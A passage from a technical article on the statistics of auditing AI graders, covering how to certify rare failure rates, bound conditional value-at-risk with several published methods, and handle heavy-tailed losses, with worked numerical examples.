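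If an auditor chooses between different prompts for the same model, pass thresholds or severity cut-offs after seeing the results, each option counts as a separate claim. So does each bound in a report that gives one for each of 12 hazard categories and presents all 12 as holding at once. PresenceBench shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change the result of a significance test. One of its model set-ups had 6 safety failures in 72 cases and another had 1 in 72. The p-value for this difference rose from 0.116 to 0.579 after a Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, for the other safety comparisons.

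Ranking graders involves many comparisons at once, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a set of plausible ranks for each system instead of a single order. Checking the results repeatedly as labels arrive also adds statistical claims and needs a different correction.

### Certifying a limit and estimating a rate

Certifying that a rate is below a limit takes far fewer labels than measuring the rate precisely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The standard error of an estimate is about √(p/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of labels, so a standard error of one in a million, a tenth of the rate, requires 10 million labels. A sample of that size should contain about 100 failures, and in general an estimate based on k failures has a relative standard error of about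 1/√k. About 300,000 labels with no failures would be enough to certify a rate below 1 in 100,000.

Kim and colleagues worked with arithmetic problems, where a program can check every answer. They cut the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on inputs that tend to cause failures, a form of importance sampling. For the company, collecting 10 million labels would require experts to read ten months of outputs.

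Certification is cheaper only if the grader's true failure rate is far below the limit. A grader with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would get through 300,000 labels without a failure only one time in twenty. To have a 90 per cent chance of result A, and thus of a 0.0003 bound, a grader needs a true rate of about 1 in 95,000, nearly 30 times lower than the bound. An auditor should calculate the chance of passing before buying labels, since an acceptable grader may be likely to fail the test.

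Comparing two systems takes even more prompts. Kaur estimates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with 80 per cent probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each system, compared with 299 prompts without a failure to certify that one system's rate is below 1 per cent.

### Bayesian bounds

The exact bound controls how often the auditor's rule errs over repeated samples. A Bayesian bound gives a probability for the failure rate, but it requires a prior, which is a distribution of the auditor's beliefs before the audit. If the prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), k failures in n labels update it to Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Setting a = b = 1 treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand and gives 95 per cent bounds of 0.0003 for result A and 0.00092 for result B, the same as the exact bounds.

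The choice of prior matters most when the sample contains no failures. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common choice for an auditor without strong beliefs, and it lowers the bound for result A to 0.00019. Moving the prior's first parameter, *a*, closer to 0 brings the bound as near to 0 as the auditor likes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had a similar problem with software that had never failed in testing. A standard prior for total ignorance gave them no usable probabilities, so they treated all failure rates as equally likely instead.

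With that prior, they showed that software which has run for some time without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again without failure. A version of this holds for graders. With the uniform prior, after n clean labels the probability that the next m outputs also contain no severe false pass is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After result A, this is about one half for the next 10,000 outputs and about 1 per cent for the other 990,000 outputs in the month.

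Real prior evidence can tighten the bound. A Beta(1, b) prior has the same effect as b − 1 earlier labels without a failure. If last month's audit also had 10,000 labels without a failure, and neither the grader nor the kind of outputs has changed, the bound falls to 0.00015. To reach 0.00003, the auditor would need prior evidence equivalent to 90,000 such labels, nine times what the current audit provides. The certificate would then depend mostly on the prior, which the auditor would have to justify.

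Kaur separates the evidence in a clean test from the prior by comparing how likely the result is under two candidate failure rates. Result A is about 150 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, but only 1.6 times as likely at 1 in 20,000 as at 1 in 10,000. Someone who thought those last two rates equally probable before the audit should afterwards give the lower one a probability of only 62 per cent.

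### The argument over ultra-reliable software

In the 1990s, engineers debated the same problem for software whose failure could kill people. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that, without prior beliefs, it takes a billion hours of failure-free operation to conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours. In one of their examples, to accept a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of failure-free testing, an observer had to start out thinking there was a 46 per cent chance that the software would last a million hours.

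The same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that with 10,000 copies of such a system running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but take little time to test. These could be certified to this standard because testers could run through many years' worth of inputs quickly. Graders take seconds to run, but Butler and Finelli added that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. For a grader, an expert would have to judge every output.

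Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence, including good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proofs, could make up the shortfall. They concluded that each could raise confidence a little but that even together they fell well short. They returned to the subject about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but this made doubts about the test itself more important, such as whether the source of the correct answers was reliable. In a grader audit, that source is the reference labels, and buying more of them doesn't remove the limit set by their errors.

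Some engineers took the argument as a reason to reject probabilities for design faults altogether, while others used it to defend certifying aircraft software by good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) agreed that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case, but argued that it is possible in at least one meaningful case and that relying only on standards can miss chances to reduce risk.

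Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the aviation comparison to AI but doesn't adopt the one-in-a-billion figure as a target, because AI lacks the failure statistics and stable conditions needed to make such a number meaningful. He argues that stronger safety claims should require stronger evidence when failures would be more severe and harder to reverse.

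The company would run into the same limit even with a looser standard than aviation's. To certify an average of less than one severe false pass a month, it would have to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000,000. That takes about 3 million clean labels, three times the number of outputs in the month. For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extreme reliability. They cited guidance for the British nuclear industry that engineers could never assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. For result A, this means planning for a grader that misses 3 per cent of violations and having another safeguard to limit the harm.

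If the other safeguard is a second grader with the same 3 per cent bound, the company can't multiply the two bounds to claim a joint bound of 0.09 per cent. In experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. The auditor can test the two graders as a pair by counting only the severe violations that both pass, but if there are none among 10,000 labelled outputs, the bound for the pair is still 0.0003 of all outputs.

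## Bounding the average of the worst losses when loss has a maximum

CVaR accounts for the size of severe losses, whereas a bound on the rate of severe failures counts a loss of 0.2 the same as a loss of 1. Several published results give upper bounds on CVaR when the loss can't exceed a known maximum b. On the same 10,000 labels, these bounds differ by a factor of up to 40.

Results A and B from the last section show the difference when β = δ = 0.05 and b = 1. Suppose only false passes carry a loss, and every labelled output has a loss of 0 except the four severe false passes in result B. Even a grader that passed everything would then have a CVaR of at most 0.2, so a bound above 0.2 can't show that the grader is better than no grader.

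### Estimating CVaR from the sample

The usual estimate applies Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to the sample instead of to all outputs:

Ĉ = min over w of { w + Σ (Lᵢ − w)+ / (βn) }

In practice the auditor averages the largest βn of the n losses, counting part of a loss if βn isn't a whole number. Here βn is 500, so the estimate is 0 for result A and (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 500 = 0.0044 for result B.

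This estimate tends to be too low because the auditor picks the w that gives the lowest value on the sample, and the average of such minimums can't exceed the minimum of the averages. For example, a grader that fails on exactly 5 per cent of outputs, each time with a loss of 1, has a CVaR of 1. The estimate averages about 0.83 with 100 labels and about 0.98 with 10,000. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, trace much of the difficulty of working with CVaR to the threshold w, which has to be estimated from the same data as the average loss above it.

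### Adding a margin to the estimate

The simplest upper bound adds a fixed margin to the estimate. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR ≤ Ĉ + b √(5 ln(3/δ) / (βn)).

For 10,000 labels, the margin is √(5 × 4.09 / 500), or 0.202. The bound is therefore 0.202 for result A and 0.207 for result B. Both are just above the 0.2 that a grader that passes every output could reach.

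The margin depends on βn, the number of labels in the tail, because (L − w)+ is above zero on at most a fraction β of outputs when w is the VaR. The variance of (L − w)+ is therefore at most βb², so its sample average has a standard deviation of at most b√(β/n). Dividing by β gives b/√(βn).

No method can improve on this rate for every possible loss. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves a matching limit for programs that learn by trial and error which of several options has the least bad tail. The proof compares two failure rates that are hard to tell apart but have quite different CVaRs. At β = 0.05, a grader that fails completely on 5 per cent of outputs has a CVaR of 1, and one that fails completely on 4.5 per cent has a CVaR of 0.9. An auditor would need about 20,000 labels to tell these two graders apart with 95 per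 cent reliability in both directions.

The constant in Brown's margin leaves more room for improvement. With 10,000 labels and hundreds of sizeable losses in the tail, a normal approximation would give a margin of at most 0.072, about a third of Brown's. But the approximation comes with no guarantee, and it is unreliable when there are few failures.

Brown's proof also assumes a continuous loss, and audit losses, most of which are exactly 0, violate this assumption. Wang and colleagues object to earlier uses of Brown's result for this reason, and prove a bound for any loss between 0 and 1, continuous or not. They state it for rewards, where low values are bad, but it applies equally to one minus the loss. Their margin is

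√(3 ln(2/δ) / (βn)) + 15 ln(2/δ) / (βn),

which is about 0.26 for 10,000 labels. The true margin from their argument is probably larger. The printed proof bounds two sources of error, the sampling error at a fixed threshold and the error in estimating the threshold, but carries only the second into the final formula. Adding the first back raises the margin to about 0.4, so the rate in this result is more trustworthy than its constants.

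Brown's proof uses the continuity assumption, but the result doesn't seem to need it. Suppose the auditor adds to every loss an independent random amount between 0 and one millionth. The new loss has a continuous distribution, so Brown's theorem applies to it, and the CVaR and its estimate each change by at most one millionth. The same argument works for any smaller amount, so Brown's margin must also hold for the original losses, without any added noise.

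### Shifting the whole distribution

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, first bound the entire distribution of losses and then calculate the highest CVaR that this bound allows. They rely on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which dates from 1956 and which Massart sharpened in 1990. For every loss level x, let F̂(x) be the share of sampled losses at or below x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share is nowhere lower than F̂(x) − ε, where

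ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This bound holds at all loss levels at once, with no correction for the number of levels. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart inequality* (2024) works down from the highest losses. Given the number of sampled losses at or below one level, the number at or below any lower level follows a binomial distribution. The errors at different levels are closely linked as a result, so a single argument can control them all.

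To get the bound on CVaR, the auditor takes the lowest fraction ε of the sampled losses, moves them up to the maximum b, and calculates the CVaR of the altered sample. The true distribution can't have a higher CVaR unless it lies outside the band. Pariente and Indelman showed that the result, whose original form is hard to interpret, is a weighted average of the maximum loss and an ordinary estimate at a smaller tail fraction:

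CVaR ≤ (ε/β) b + (1 − ε/β) Ĉ(β − ε)

Here Ĉ(β − ε) is the average of the worst fraction β − ε of the sample. For 10,000 labels, ε is 0.0122, so the method treats about 122 of result A's 10,000 correct verdicts as the worst possible failures. Dividing by the 500 outputs in the tail gives a bound of 0.245. For result B, the four real failures raise the bound to 0.249.

If ε is at least β, the moved losses fill the entire tail and the bound is b. The auditor therefore learns nothing until n exceeds ln(1/δ) / (2β²), which is about 600 labels at β = 0.05 and 15,000 at β = 0.01. The second figure is more than the company's budget.

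The bound applies to any distribution, continuous or not, but the loss must have a maximum, b. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) states that the bound depends on this maximum but not on the minimum loss. This corrects the original paper, which said that the upper bound doesn't depend on the maximum. For result A the bound is 0.245b, so raising b from 1 to 10 raises it tenfold.

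Thomas and Learned-Miller found their bound significantly tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments, but it is looser for results A and B because of the losses that the moved ones push out of the tail. The bound exceeds the estimate by ε/β times the difference between b and the average of these displaced losses. In a grader audit the displaced losses are usually 0, so the difference between the bound and the estimate is the full εb/β. If the displaced losses averaged more than about 0.17, the bound would be tighter than Brown's at β = 0.05.

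If the displaced losses are 0, Brown's margin is smaller than the margin from the shifted distribution when β is below about 0.07. As β shrinks, Brown's margin grows in proportion to 1/√β and the other in proportion to 1/β.

### A margin that shrinks with CVaR

Both margins depend on how large the loss could be, even when the sample contains hardly any loss. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) gives a bound that depends on the CVaR itself, so it can be much tighter for a good grader.

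CVaR, the average loss on the worst fraction β of outputs, equals the average of reweighted losses over all outputs. At β = 0.05, the losses on the worst 5 per cent of outputs have weight 20 and the others have weight 0. If the losses run from 0 to 1, no reweighted loss exceeds 1/β, and the average of their squares is at most CVaR/β. When CVaR is small, the reweighted losses therefore have a small variance, and Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound that takes variance into account, gives a small margin.

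The result needs two events to hold, so the auditor gives each an error probability of δ/2. Writing Λ for ln(2/δ) / (βn), the bound is the largest value of C that satisfies

C ≤ Ĉ + max(√(2.4 C Λ), 3Λ) + C (√(Λ/2) + Λ/3).

The last term is needed because the share of the auditor's sample that comes from the true tail won't be exactly 5 per cent. For 10,000 labels, Λ is 0.0074. In result A the estimate is 0, so the condition becomes C ≤ 0.0221 + 0.063C, which gives a bound of 0.024. The bound for result B is 0.029. Both are about a tenth of the bounds from the shifted distribution.

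One constant in the published proof looks too small, because the proof divides by 2 inside a square root where the standard inequality multiplies by 2. The figures of 0.024 and 0.029 still hold, because an earlier step of the same proof gives lower values, 0.021 and 0.028, even with this constant corrected.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A still tighter bound for results A and B follows directly from the definition of CVaR. Since CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds w, the expression at any single threshold can't be lower:

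CVaR ≤ w + E[(L − w)+] / β

The auditor can choose one w before seeing the data, compute an upper confidence bound on the ordinary average E[(L − w)+], and divide by β. The error probability δ applies only to this one average, and the auditor doesn't need to estimate the VaR.

At w = 0, the right-hand side is the average loss divided by β. Setting w = 0 doesn't loosen the bound when the grader errs on less than a fraction β of outputs, since the VaR is then 0. The auditor doesn't have to know in advance whether the error rate is that low, because the bound is still valid, though looser, if the grader errs more often.

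The average loss is at most b times the share of outputs with any loss, and the exact binomial bound limits that share. In result A, the share is at most 0.0003, so CVaR is at most 0.0003 / 0.05 = 0.006. In result B, the share is at most 0.00092, so CVaR is at most 0.018. The second bound is somewhat pessimistic because it counts each of the four losses as 1, although they total only 2.2.

Another option is to use the sizes of the losses through an inequality that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average of (L − w)+ is at most

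m + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7(b − w) ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where m and V are its average and variance in the sample. This is an empirical Bernstein bound, so called because it uses the sample variance in place of the unknown true variance. With w = 0, it gives 0.017 for result A and 0.028 for result B.

| Method | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, with no allowance for chance | 0 | 0.0044 |
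| Shifted distribution (Thomas and Learned-Miller) | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| Estimate plus margin (Brown) | 0.202 | 0.207 |
| Margin that shrinks with CVaR (Mhammedi and colleagues) | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| w = 0, empirical Bernstein | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| w = 0, exact binomial | 0.006 | 0.018 |

### Where the gap comes from

The DKW inequality uses the same ε at every loss level, so ε has to be large enough for the level where the sample estimate is least certain, which is the level that half of all losses exceed. With 10,000 labels, the share of sampled losses above that level has a standard deviation of 0.005, and an ε of 0.0122 is about two and a half times that. If only 3 outputs in 10,000 have losses above a level, the standard deviation is about 0.00017, and the same ε is about 70 times that. An auditor of a good grader cares mostly about such rare losses, where ε is largest relative to the sampling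 error.

The large improvement comes from the binomial and Bernstein bounds, which become much tighter when the sample contains few failures. Fixing w is not enough by itself. If the auditor sets w = 0 but bounds the average loss with Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice that uses only the maximum loss and the number of labels, the margin is b√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), or 0.0122, the same as ε. Dividing by β then gives the same bounds as before, 0.245 and 0.249.

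The band covers every loss level, so with a single δ the auditor can report the VaR and the CVaR at as many tail fractions as they like, and can choose β after seeing the results. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the DKW inequality to bound both quantiles and CVaR. Its band is two-sided, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which would raise the bound for result A to 0.27. An auditor who wants only an upper bound should use the one-sided version.

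### How many labels each bound needs

The gap between the methods is even clearer in how many labels they need. Suppose the auditor wants to certify a CVaR of at most 0.1 and the sample contains no losses.

| Method | Labels at β = 0.05 | Labels at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0, exact binomial | 598 | 2,995 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | about 2,500 | about 12,700 |
| Brown | about 41,000 | about 205,000 |
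| Thomas and Learned-Miller | about 60,000 | about 1,500,000 |

Brown's bound requires 5b² ln(3/δ) / (βm²) labels for a margin of m, so halving the margin takes four times as many labels, as it does with the shifted distribution. Halving the binomial bound takes only twice as many when the sample is clean.

At β = 0.01, the shifted-distribution method requires more labels than the company has outputs in a month. The number of labels grows as 1/β², so cutting the tail fraction β to a fifth requires 25 times as many labels, compared with five times as many for the other three methods.

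The figures for the binomial bound apply only to a sample with no losses. Brown's margin does not depend on what the sample contains, so 41,000 labels are enough for a margin of 0.1 even if the estimate is high.

### Many small errors and a few severe ones

The binomial method gives a loose bound when small errors are common. If a grader wrongly fails 2 per cent of outputs, each with a loss of 0.05, and makes no other errors, its true CVaR is 0.02. A typical sample of 10,000 would contain 200 of these errors, and counting each as a loss of 1 would give a bound of 0.45. Even the shifted distribution gives a better bound, about 0.26.

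The auditor can avoid this by bounding each severity grade separately. If the grades are v₁ < v₂ < … and v₀ is 0, the average loss is

E[L] = Σ (vₖ − vₖ₋₁) P(L ≥ vₖ).

An output with a loss of v₃, for example, appears in the first three terms, which add up to v₃. The auditor computes an exact binomial bound on each probability, dividing δ by the number of grades, and inserts the bounds into the formula. For the grader with 200 small errors, the auditor can treat everything above 0.05 as one grade with a loss of 1. At an error probability of 0.025 each, at most 2.29 per cent of outputs have a loss of 0.05 or more, and at most 0.037 per cent have a larger one. The average loss is then at most

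0.05 × 0.0229 + 0.95 × 0.00037 = 0.0015,

and the bound on CVaR is 0.03. The empirical Bernstein bound, which doesn't require fixed grades, is 0.041.

The gain is much smaller for result B. On a scale with five grades, from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2, each grade gets an error probability of 0.01, and the bound is 0.017 instead of 0.018. For result A, which has no losses to separate, the method gives a bound of 0.009, which is worse than the bound from the single count.

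Together, the separate bounds form a distribution band that is narrower where losses are rare than where they are common. The auditor must fix the grades before seeing the results, and every extra grade makes each bound slightly looser. For losses without fixed grades, statisticians have looked for bands with a similar property. *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (2023) covers a version of the DKW inequality that accounts for variance.

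### Graders that give scores

A grader that gives scores usually has some loss on almost every output, so w = 0 is a poor choice. Suppose a grader scores replies from 0 to 1, and its loss is the gap between its score and the expert's. The loss is spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 on 95 per cent of outputs, and between 0.3 and 0.7 on the other 5 per cent. The VaR is 0.3 and the CVaR is 0.5. At w = 0, the bound is the average loss of 0.1675 divided by 0.05, which is 3.35, more than three times the largest possible loss.

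For a sample of 10,000 that matches this distribution, Brown's bound is 0.70. The shifted distribution gives a bound of 0.66, because the losses it displaces from the tail are now well above 0. The bound from Mhammedi and colleagues is about 0.67 with its constant corrected, so a margin that shrinks with CVaR helps little when CVaR is high.

An auditor who guesses the VaR well can get a much tighter bound on CVaR. At w = 0.3, the empirical Bernstein bound on the average excess is 0.0120, so the bound on CVaR is 0.3 + 0.0120 / 0.05 = 0.54. The guess can come from last month's audit or from a few hundred labels set aside for the purpose.

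An auditor who is unsure of the VaR should guess high, because a guess w that is too low can loosen the bound much more than one that is too high. In this example, w = 0.4 also gives 0.54, but w = 0.2 gives 0.87. The expression w + E[(L − w)+] / β changes with w at a rate of 1 − P(L > w)/β. Above the VaR this rate is never more than 1, so a guess that is 0.1 too high adds at most 0.1. Below the VaR the rate is negative and can be as steep as −19 at β = 0.05, so a guess that is 0.1 too low could in principle add up to 1.9.

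The auditor can also try several thresholds and report the lowest bound, provided δ is divided among them. With ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, the bound in the example rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues extend this to every threshold between 0 and 1 with a very fine grid. Changing w changes (L − w)+ by at most the same amount, so the bound at the nearest grid point is almost right for the thresholds in between. The increase in the bound from dividing δ grows only with the logarithm of the number of grid points.

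### Choosing a method

For a pass/fail grader with few errors of any kind, the auditor should set w = 0 and use the exact binomial bound. When small errors are common and severe ones are rare, it is better to bound each severity grade separately, or to use the empirical Bernstein bound if the losses don't fall into grades. For a grader that gives scores, a threshold near or slightly above the expected VaR is usually best, with the empirical Bernstein bound.

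With w = 0, however, the 0.006 for result A adds no information beyond the 0.0003 upper bound on average loss, and a report should give both figures.

The bound from Mhammedi and colleagues suits an auditor who expects a low CVaR but has no basis for choosing w. Brown's bound is mainly useful for planning, because the auditor can calculate its margin before buying any labels. The shifted distribution is worth using when the auditor has many labels and wants to report several tail fractions at once, or when the losses at the edge of the tail are high.

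The auditor should choose the method before seeing the results. An auditor who instead reported the lowest of the five bounds in the comparison of results A and B would need to apply a Bonferroni correction, which would raise the binomial bound for result A from 0.006 to 0.009.

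## Heavy-tailed losses and losses with no maximum

The CVaR bounds in the previous section all depend on the maximum loss b. For losses with no obvious limit, such as the cost of a bad reply in dollars or the number of people it harms, a random sample alone can't give an upper bound on CVaR, no matter how many labels it contains.

### Why a sample alone is not enough

Suppose the company measures its loss in dollars. The grader's errors cost nothing except on 5 of the month's 1,000,000 outputs, where each one costs M dollars. Each of the auditor's n = 10,000 labels has a chance of 5 in 1,000,000, or 0.05/n, of landing on one of these five, so the chance that any label does is at most 0.05. At least 95 per cent of the time, the auditor sees 10,000 losses of $0.

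The true CVaR is the average loss divided by β, which is 0.000005 × M / 0.05, or M/10,000. If M is $1 billion, the CVaR is $100,000. Any rule for computing an upper bound gives some figure U for a sample of 10,000 zeros. If M is greater than 10,000 × U, the bound is too low at least 95 per cent of the time, although the auditor wanted at most 5 per cent. Since M has no limit, every finite U can be too low in this way. More labels don't help, because the same argument works with a smaller share and a larger M. Bahadur and Savage proved the corresponding result for the ordinary average in 1956.

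An auditor can still bound the VaR, which is 0 in this example whatever the value of M. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound on the VaR that needs no assumption about the tail. For 10,000 labels and β = 0.05, a binomial calculation gives roughly the 460th largest loss in the sample as an upper confidence bound on the VaR.

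Bounds on failure rates also remain valid. If none of the 10,000 labelled outputs cost anything, at most 0.03 per cent of all outputs cost anything. The auditor can then cap every loss at $1 million and bound the CVaR of the capped loss at 0.0003 × $1,000,000 / 0.05 = $6,000. But the sample doesn't rule out 300 outputs a month that each cost more than $1 million, so an auditor who reports the $6,000 should also report the cap and the bound on the share of losses above it.

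Some losses have a real maximum. For example, a contract can cap the company's liability at $1 million per incident, but that cap doesn't limit other people's losses.

### Assuming a bounded moment

Without a maximum, statisticians usually assume instead that, for some exponent p between 1 and 2,

E|L|^p ≤ u,

where u is a known number. (In this section p is an exponent, not a failure rate.) A loss of M on a share q of outputs contributes qM^p to this average, so M can be at most (u/q)^(1/p). Its contribution to the average loss, qM, is then at most u^(1/p) q^(1 − 1/p), which shrinks to zero as q does. Rare losses can still be very large, but the rarer they are, the less they can add to the average.

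Hölder's inequality extends this calculation to losses of different sizes. Combined with the fact that CVaR is at most the average loss divided by β, it gives an explicit bound for a grader with few errors:

CVaR ≤ u^(1/p) P(L > 0)^(1 − 1/p) / β.

For a clean sample of 10,000, P(L > 0) is at most 0.0003. The table assumes u^(1/p) is $1,000. This quantity is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large losses, and at p = 2 it is the root mean square.

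| Assumption | Bound on CVaR before any labels | Bound after 10,000 clean labels | Increase in labels needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss above $1,000 | $1,000 | $6 | 2 times |
| p = 2 | $4,470 | $346 | 4 times |
| p = 1.5 | $7,370 | $1,340 | 8 times |
| p = 1.2 | $12,140 | $5,170 | 64 times |

The auditor can't estimate u from the sample. |L|^p has no maximum either, so a sample can miss the losses that contribute most to its average, just as it missed the five outputs above. The auditor has to get u from another source, such as records of claims after similar incidents, and the bound's reliability depends on that source.

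For graders that err often, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, propose an estimate that leaves out the very largest losses:

Ĉ = (1/(βn)) × the sum of every Lᵢ with v̂ ≤ Lᵢ ≤ Bᵢ, where Bᵢ = (u i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p).

Here v̂ is the VaR of the sample and i is the position of the label in the sequence. A loss above Bᵢ counts as zero. With p = 1.5 and u^(1/p) = $1,000, the limit Bᵢ is about $480 for the first label and $223,000 for the last of 10,000. A $50,000 loss therefore counts only if it comes after about the 1,060th label.

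Leaving out losses above a limit B lowers the expected contribution of each label by at most u/B^(p − 1), because L^p is at least B^(p − 1)L whenever L exceeds B. A higher limit reduces this bias but lets a single loss move the estimate more. The formula for Bᵢ balances these two effects, and the error then falls as n^(−(p − 1)/p). Halving the error takes 8 times as many labels at p = 1.5 and 4 times as many at p = 2.

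This result gives a rate of improvement but no usable certificate. The bound contains a constant that depends on the unknown distribution of losses, and the paper gives no value for it. The theorem also assumes a continuous loss, whereas most audit losses are exactly 0. Even the part of the margin that the proof does spell out is large. It is

(5u^(1/p)/β) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^(1 − 1/p),

or about $6,700 for 10,000 labels at p = 1.5. The moment assumption alone already limits CVaR to $7,370.

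### Corrupted labels and unstable comparisons

Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions about the tail, and they don't require a continuous loss. However, their printed margin for a single grader is unsuitable for an audit because it limits how far the estimate can exceed the true CVaR, and an auditor needs to know how far it can fall short. The margin's constant also looks too small. If 6 outputs in a million have the largest loss that the moment condition allows at p = 1.5, a sample of 10,000 has a 5.8 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. When it does, the estimate exceeds the true CVaR by about twice the stated margin, but the margin should fail at most 5 per cent of the time.

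The same paper analyses samples in which someone has corrupted a fraction ε of the losses without having seen the sample. Its method splits the sample into blocks and caps the extreme losses in each. For each threshold w, it averages (L − w)+ within every block and takes the median of these averages, which a few corrupted blocks can't move far. It then chooses the w that gives the lowest estimated CVaR. More labels shrink one part of the error but not the other, which is of order u^(1/p) ε^(1 − 1/p) / β.

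Expert mistakes are one source of such corruption. If 1 per cent of losses are wrong, the second part is about $4,300 at p = 1.5 and u^(1/p) = $1,000, ignoring an unspecified constant. To halve it, the auditor would have to cut the rate of wrong losses to an eighth of that, or 0.125 per cent.

Heavy tails also make it harder to choose between graders. In the company's sample, a single $1 million loss adds $2,000 to the estimated CVaR, because the tail contains 500 labels. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which one option has a strictly lower true CVaR, yet changing a single observation can reverse the ranking in the sample. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only about as fast as n^(1 − p), so at p = 1.5, reducing it by a factor of 10 requires about 100 times as many labels. An auditor comparing graders on dollar losses should therefore check whether removing the largest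 loss changes the ranking.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, takes a different approach. The auditor picks a high threshold t and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it:

P(L − t > y, given L > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how large the excesses typically are, and the tail index ξ describes how quickly large ones become rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, losses can't exceed t + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. Far out in the tail, a loss ten times as large is about 100 times as rare at ξ = 0.5 and only about ten times as rare at ξ = 1. The average of |L|^p is finite only if ξ is below 1/p, so the moment assumption at p = 1.5 requires ξ to be below two-thirds.

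The average excess over t is the area under this curve, which is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. At ξ = 1, losses from $1 million to $10 million, from $10 million to $100 million, and in every later tenfold range add the same amount to the average. The average and the CVaR are therefore infinite, as they are for any higher ξ.

If t is the VaR at β = 0.05, the CVaR is t + σ/(1 − ξ). The fitted curve also gives the CVaR for tail fractions so small that few labels fall in the tail. At β = 0.0005, for example, the tail would contain only 5 of the company's 10,000 labels.

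| ξ | CVaR above t at β = 0.05 | CVaR above t at β = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0σ | 5.6σ |
| 0.2 | 1.25σ | 10.7σ |
| 0.5 | 2σ | 38σ |
| 0.8 | 5σ | 248σ |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The CVaR estimate depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 500 such losses and an estimated ξ above about 0.86, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on ξ reaches 1, so the auditor can't rule out an infinite CVaR. A tail can't be fitted for a pass/fail grader like the one in result B, which has only four losses above zero.

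The generalised Pareto formula is exact only in the limit as the threshold rises, so using it at any threshold chosen in practice means making an assumption about losses that nobody has seen. In the example with five high-loss outputs, the sample contains none of them, so a formula fitted to that sample would miss them too.

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, examines the practice of allowing for a wrong model by taking the highest CVaR over a set of similar distributions. Standard definitions of "similar" admit distributions with heavier tails than the original, so the worst-case CVaR can grow like a power of the original CVaR. With an exponent of 1.5, a CVaR of 10,000 would become 1,000,000. Deo avoids this by extrapolating from a less extreme tail fraction and excluding heavier tails. This gives more useful figures but assumes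 that the tail keeps its observed shape beyond the data.

### False findings about tail shape

Language-model researchers have begun to report ξ, partly because heavy-tailed grading errors can make it dangerous to train a model against a grader's scores. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether ξ reveals differences between models that the average and CVaR miss. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset designed to elicit toxic text, and the classifier Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. The study examines the tail of these scores rather than the classifier's errors, but an auditor estimating ξ for a grader's losses faces the same statistical problems.

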